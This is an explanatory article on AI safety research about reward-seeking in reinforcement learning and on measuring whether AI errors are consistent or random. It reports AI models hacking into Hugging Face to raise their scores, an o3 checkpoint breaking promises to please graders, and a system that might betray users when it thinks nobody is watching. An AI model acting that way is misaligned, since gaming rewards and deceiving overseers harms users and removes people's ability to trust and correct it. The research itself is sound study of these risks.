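Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) offers a mathematical way to test arguments of this kind. It introduces trait selection decomposition, which measures the different pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. Most arguments about why a trait spreads have been qualitative, and Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research want measurements that let researchers compare and test them.

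An invented model shows how variety could favour reward-seeking. Suppose a system is trained for 12 rounds, divided equally among several kinds of task. It starts with a specialised habit for each kind, with a strength of 1, and a general habit of working out what the grader wants, with a strength of 1/1,024. Each round doubles the strength of every habit that helped, and the general habit helps every time.

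| Kinds of task | Rounds for each kind | Final strength of each special habit | Final strength of the general habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4,096 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The general habit gets the same amount of practice in every row. It prevails over the special habits in the last row because variety leaves each of them with so little practice.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a different toy model. However rare reward-seeking is at the start, enough variety can make it dominate by the end. A comment on *Physics of RL* adds that what the system learns in one environment must carry over to the others. If the system had to learn separately how to satisfy each grader, the general habit of seeking reward would get no more practice than the specialized habits. The comment also notes that some motivations may dominate because they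 help a system improve faster. A model that thinks about reward may try more promising strategies, even if it carries them out badly at first.

But trying to do what the user wants also helps with almost any task, so variety should favour it as well as reward-seeking. The two strategies earn different rewards only where the grader makes mistakes. If both started equally strong and the grader wrongly rejected what the user wanted in one round out of 12, reward-seeking would end up twice as strong. If helpfulness started out more than twice as strong, it would still end up stronger. The outcome therefore depends as much on the starting point and the quality of the graders as on variety.

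If the argument about variety is right, broad training can produce a goal that no single task would have taught. A system built only to learn could therefore acquire such a goal from the breadth of its training, which the capacity claim treats as neutral. The general learner that Silver and Sutton propose would be trained in this way, because it would draw its rewards from many measurements.

Meinke, a co-author of both Apollo studies, thinks models already tend to become reward-seeking. He cites an incident where AI models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Training had surely never rewarded them for that. He believes they did it because they were pursuing a high score and had found a new way to get one.

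Bronson Schoen, another of Højmark's co-authors, is more cautious about applying their results to that incident. The models in their experiments had almost certainly never trained alongside other agents, while newer models presumably have. Some of the models involved in the incident didn't behave as if they were simply maximising their own reward for the current task. Schoen considers these cases the most important to understand.

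### Consistent errors and random errors

A system that breaks into a company to raise its score is pursuing a goal, but many AI failures look more like confusion. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Hot Mess of AI* which kind of failure to expect as systems become more capable. If very capable systems mostly fail at random, a wrong learned goal will explain less of the damage they do.

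They give a system the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the system's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how much the results differ from their own average. The share of the error that is random is then:

error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error, added up over all the tasks

A value of 0 means that the system always makes the same mistake, and 1 means that its mistakes cancel out on average. Suppose several robots are meant to pack 10 jars in each box. A robot that packs two different numbers of jars packs each number equally often.

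| Robot | Jars in a box | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 7 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Erratic | 7 or 13 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Mixed | 5 or 11 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 0.69 |
| Mixed, after more training | 9 or 13 | 11 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |

The steady robot behaves as if it had the wrong goal, and the erratic one as if it had the right goal but poor control. More training reduces both the bias and the variance of the mixed robot, but its error-incoherence rises because the bias falls faster. A system that is more incoherent in this sense is therefore not necessarily less reliable.

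Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a probability-based version of the formula, and other versions gave similar results.

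The clearest finding is that the longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more random its errors became. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more random.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones on every group of questions. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as random as those of smaller models, although this trend was noisy.

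In a separate experiment, the team trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical curve. Larger models got closer, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, meaning they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. This is encouraging for anyone who worries about capable systems with wrong goals, though these models were trained only on the right goal.

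Averaging several answers reduces the random part of the error. With o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. If the first mixed robot could average nine attempts at a box, its variance would fall from 9 to 1, its bias² would stay at 4, and its error-incoherence would drop from 0.69 to 0.2. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is often impossible in the real world, because a system can't take back an action and try again. A larger reasoning budget also made most models slightly more coherent, but the effect was much smaller than the differences between long and short attempts.

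Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. The results from the late o3 checkpoint seem to conflict with this, but the two studies measured different things. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with known correct answers and believe that the objectives were well specified. They divide bias into the system's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people intended. Breaking a promise to please a grader is an error of the second kind. The researchers worry that where an objective is badly specified, this second kind will come to dominate as more capable systems get rid of the other errors.

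Their measure can also make a deliberate choice look random. If a task has only two outcomes and a system fails with probability *p*, then in the squared version of the formula, bias² is *p*² and variance is *p*(1 − *p*). They add up to *p*, so the error-incoherence is 1 − *p*. A system that betrays its user once in 100 attempts scores 0.99, even if it deliberately chooses an attempt when it thinks nobody is watching.

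If we treat all the late o3 checkpoint's attempts as repetitions of one task and count every broken promise as an error, the same calculation gives 0.13 when the checkpoint believes that the grader rewards finishing and 0.91 when it believes that the grader rewards honesty. By this measure, its errors are consistent in the first case and largely random in the second, although in both it mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded. Measuring randomness across repeated attempts therefore can't replace an experiment that changes what the system believes.

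All the models that Hägele and colleagues tested date from 2025, and newer models have been trained differently. It isn't clear whether longer reasoning still goes with more random errors, or whether it would in a system that could notice and correct its own mistakes over a long task. Variance builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it, so a system with better error correction could become more coherent as well as more capable.

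In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Schoen doubted that current incidents involve models with consistent long-term plans, and thought that most of these models are trying to please their graders. But he warned that a model with a lasting goal of its own could behave exactly like one that was only trying to beat a test. The experiment with opposite beliefs wouldn't necessarily separate them either. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to avoid being changed. The difference would appear only when the grader no longer had any power over what the model wanted. That is more likely to happen during long tasks, and companies are now training models for much longer ones.
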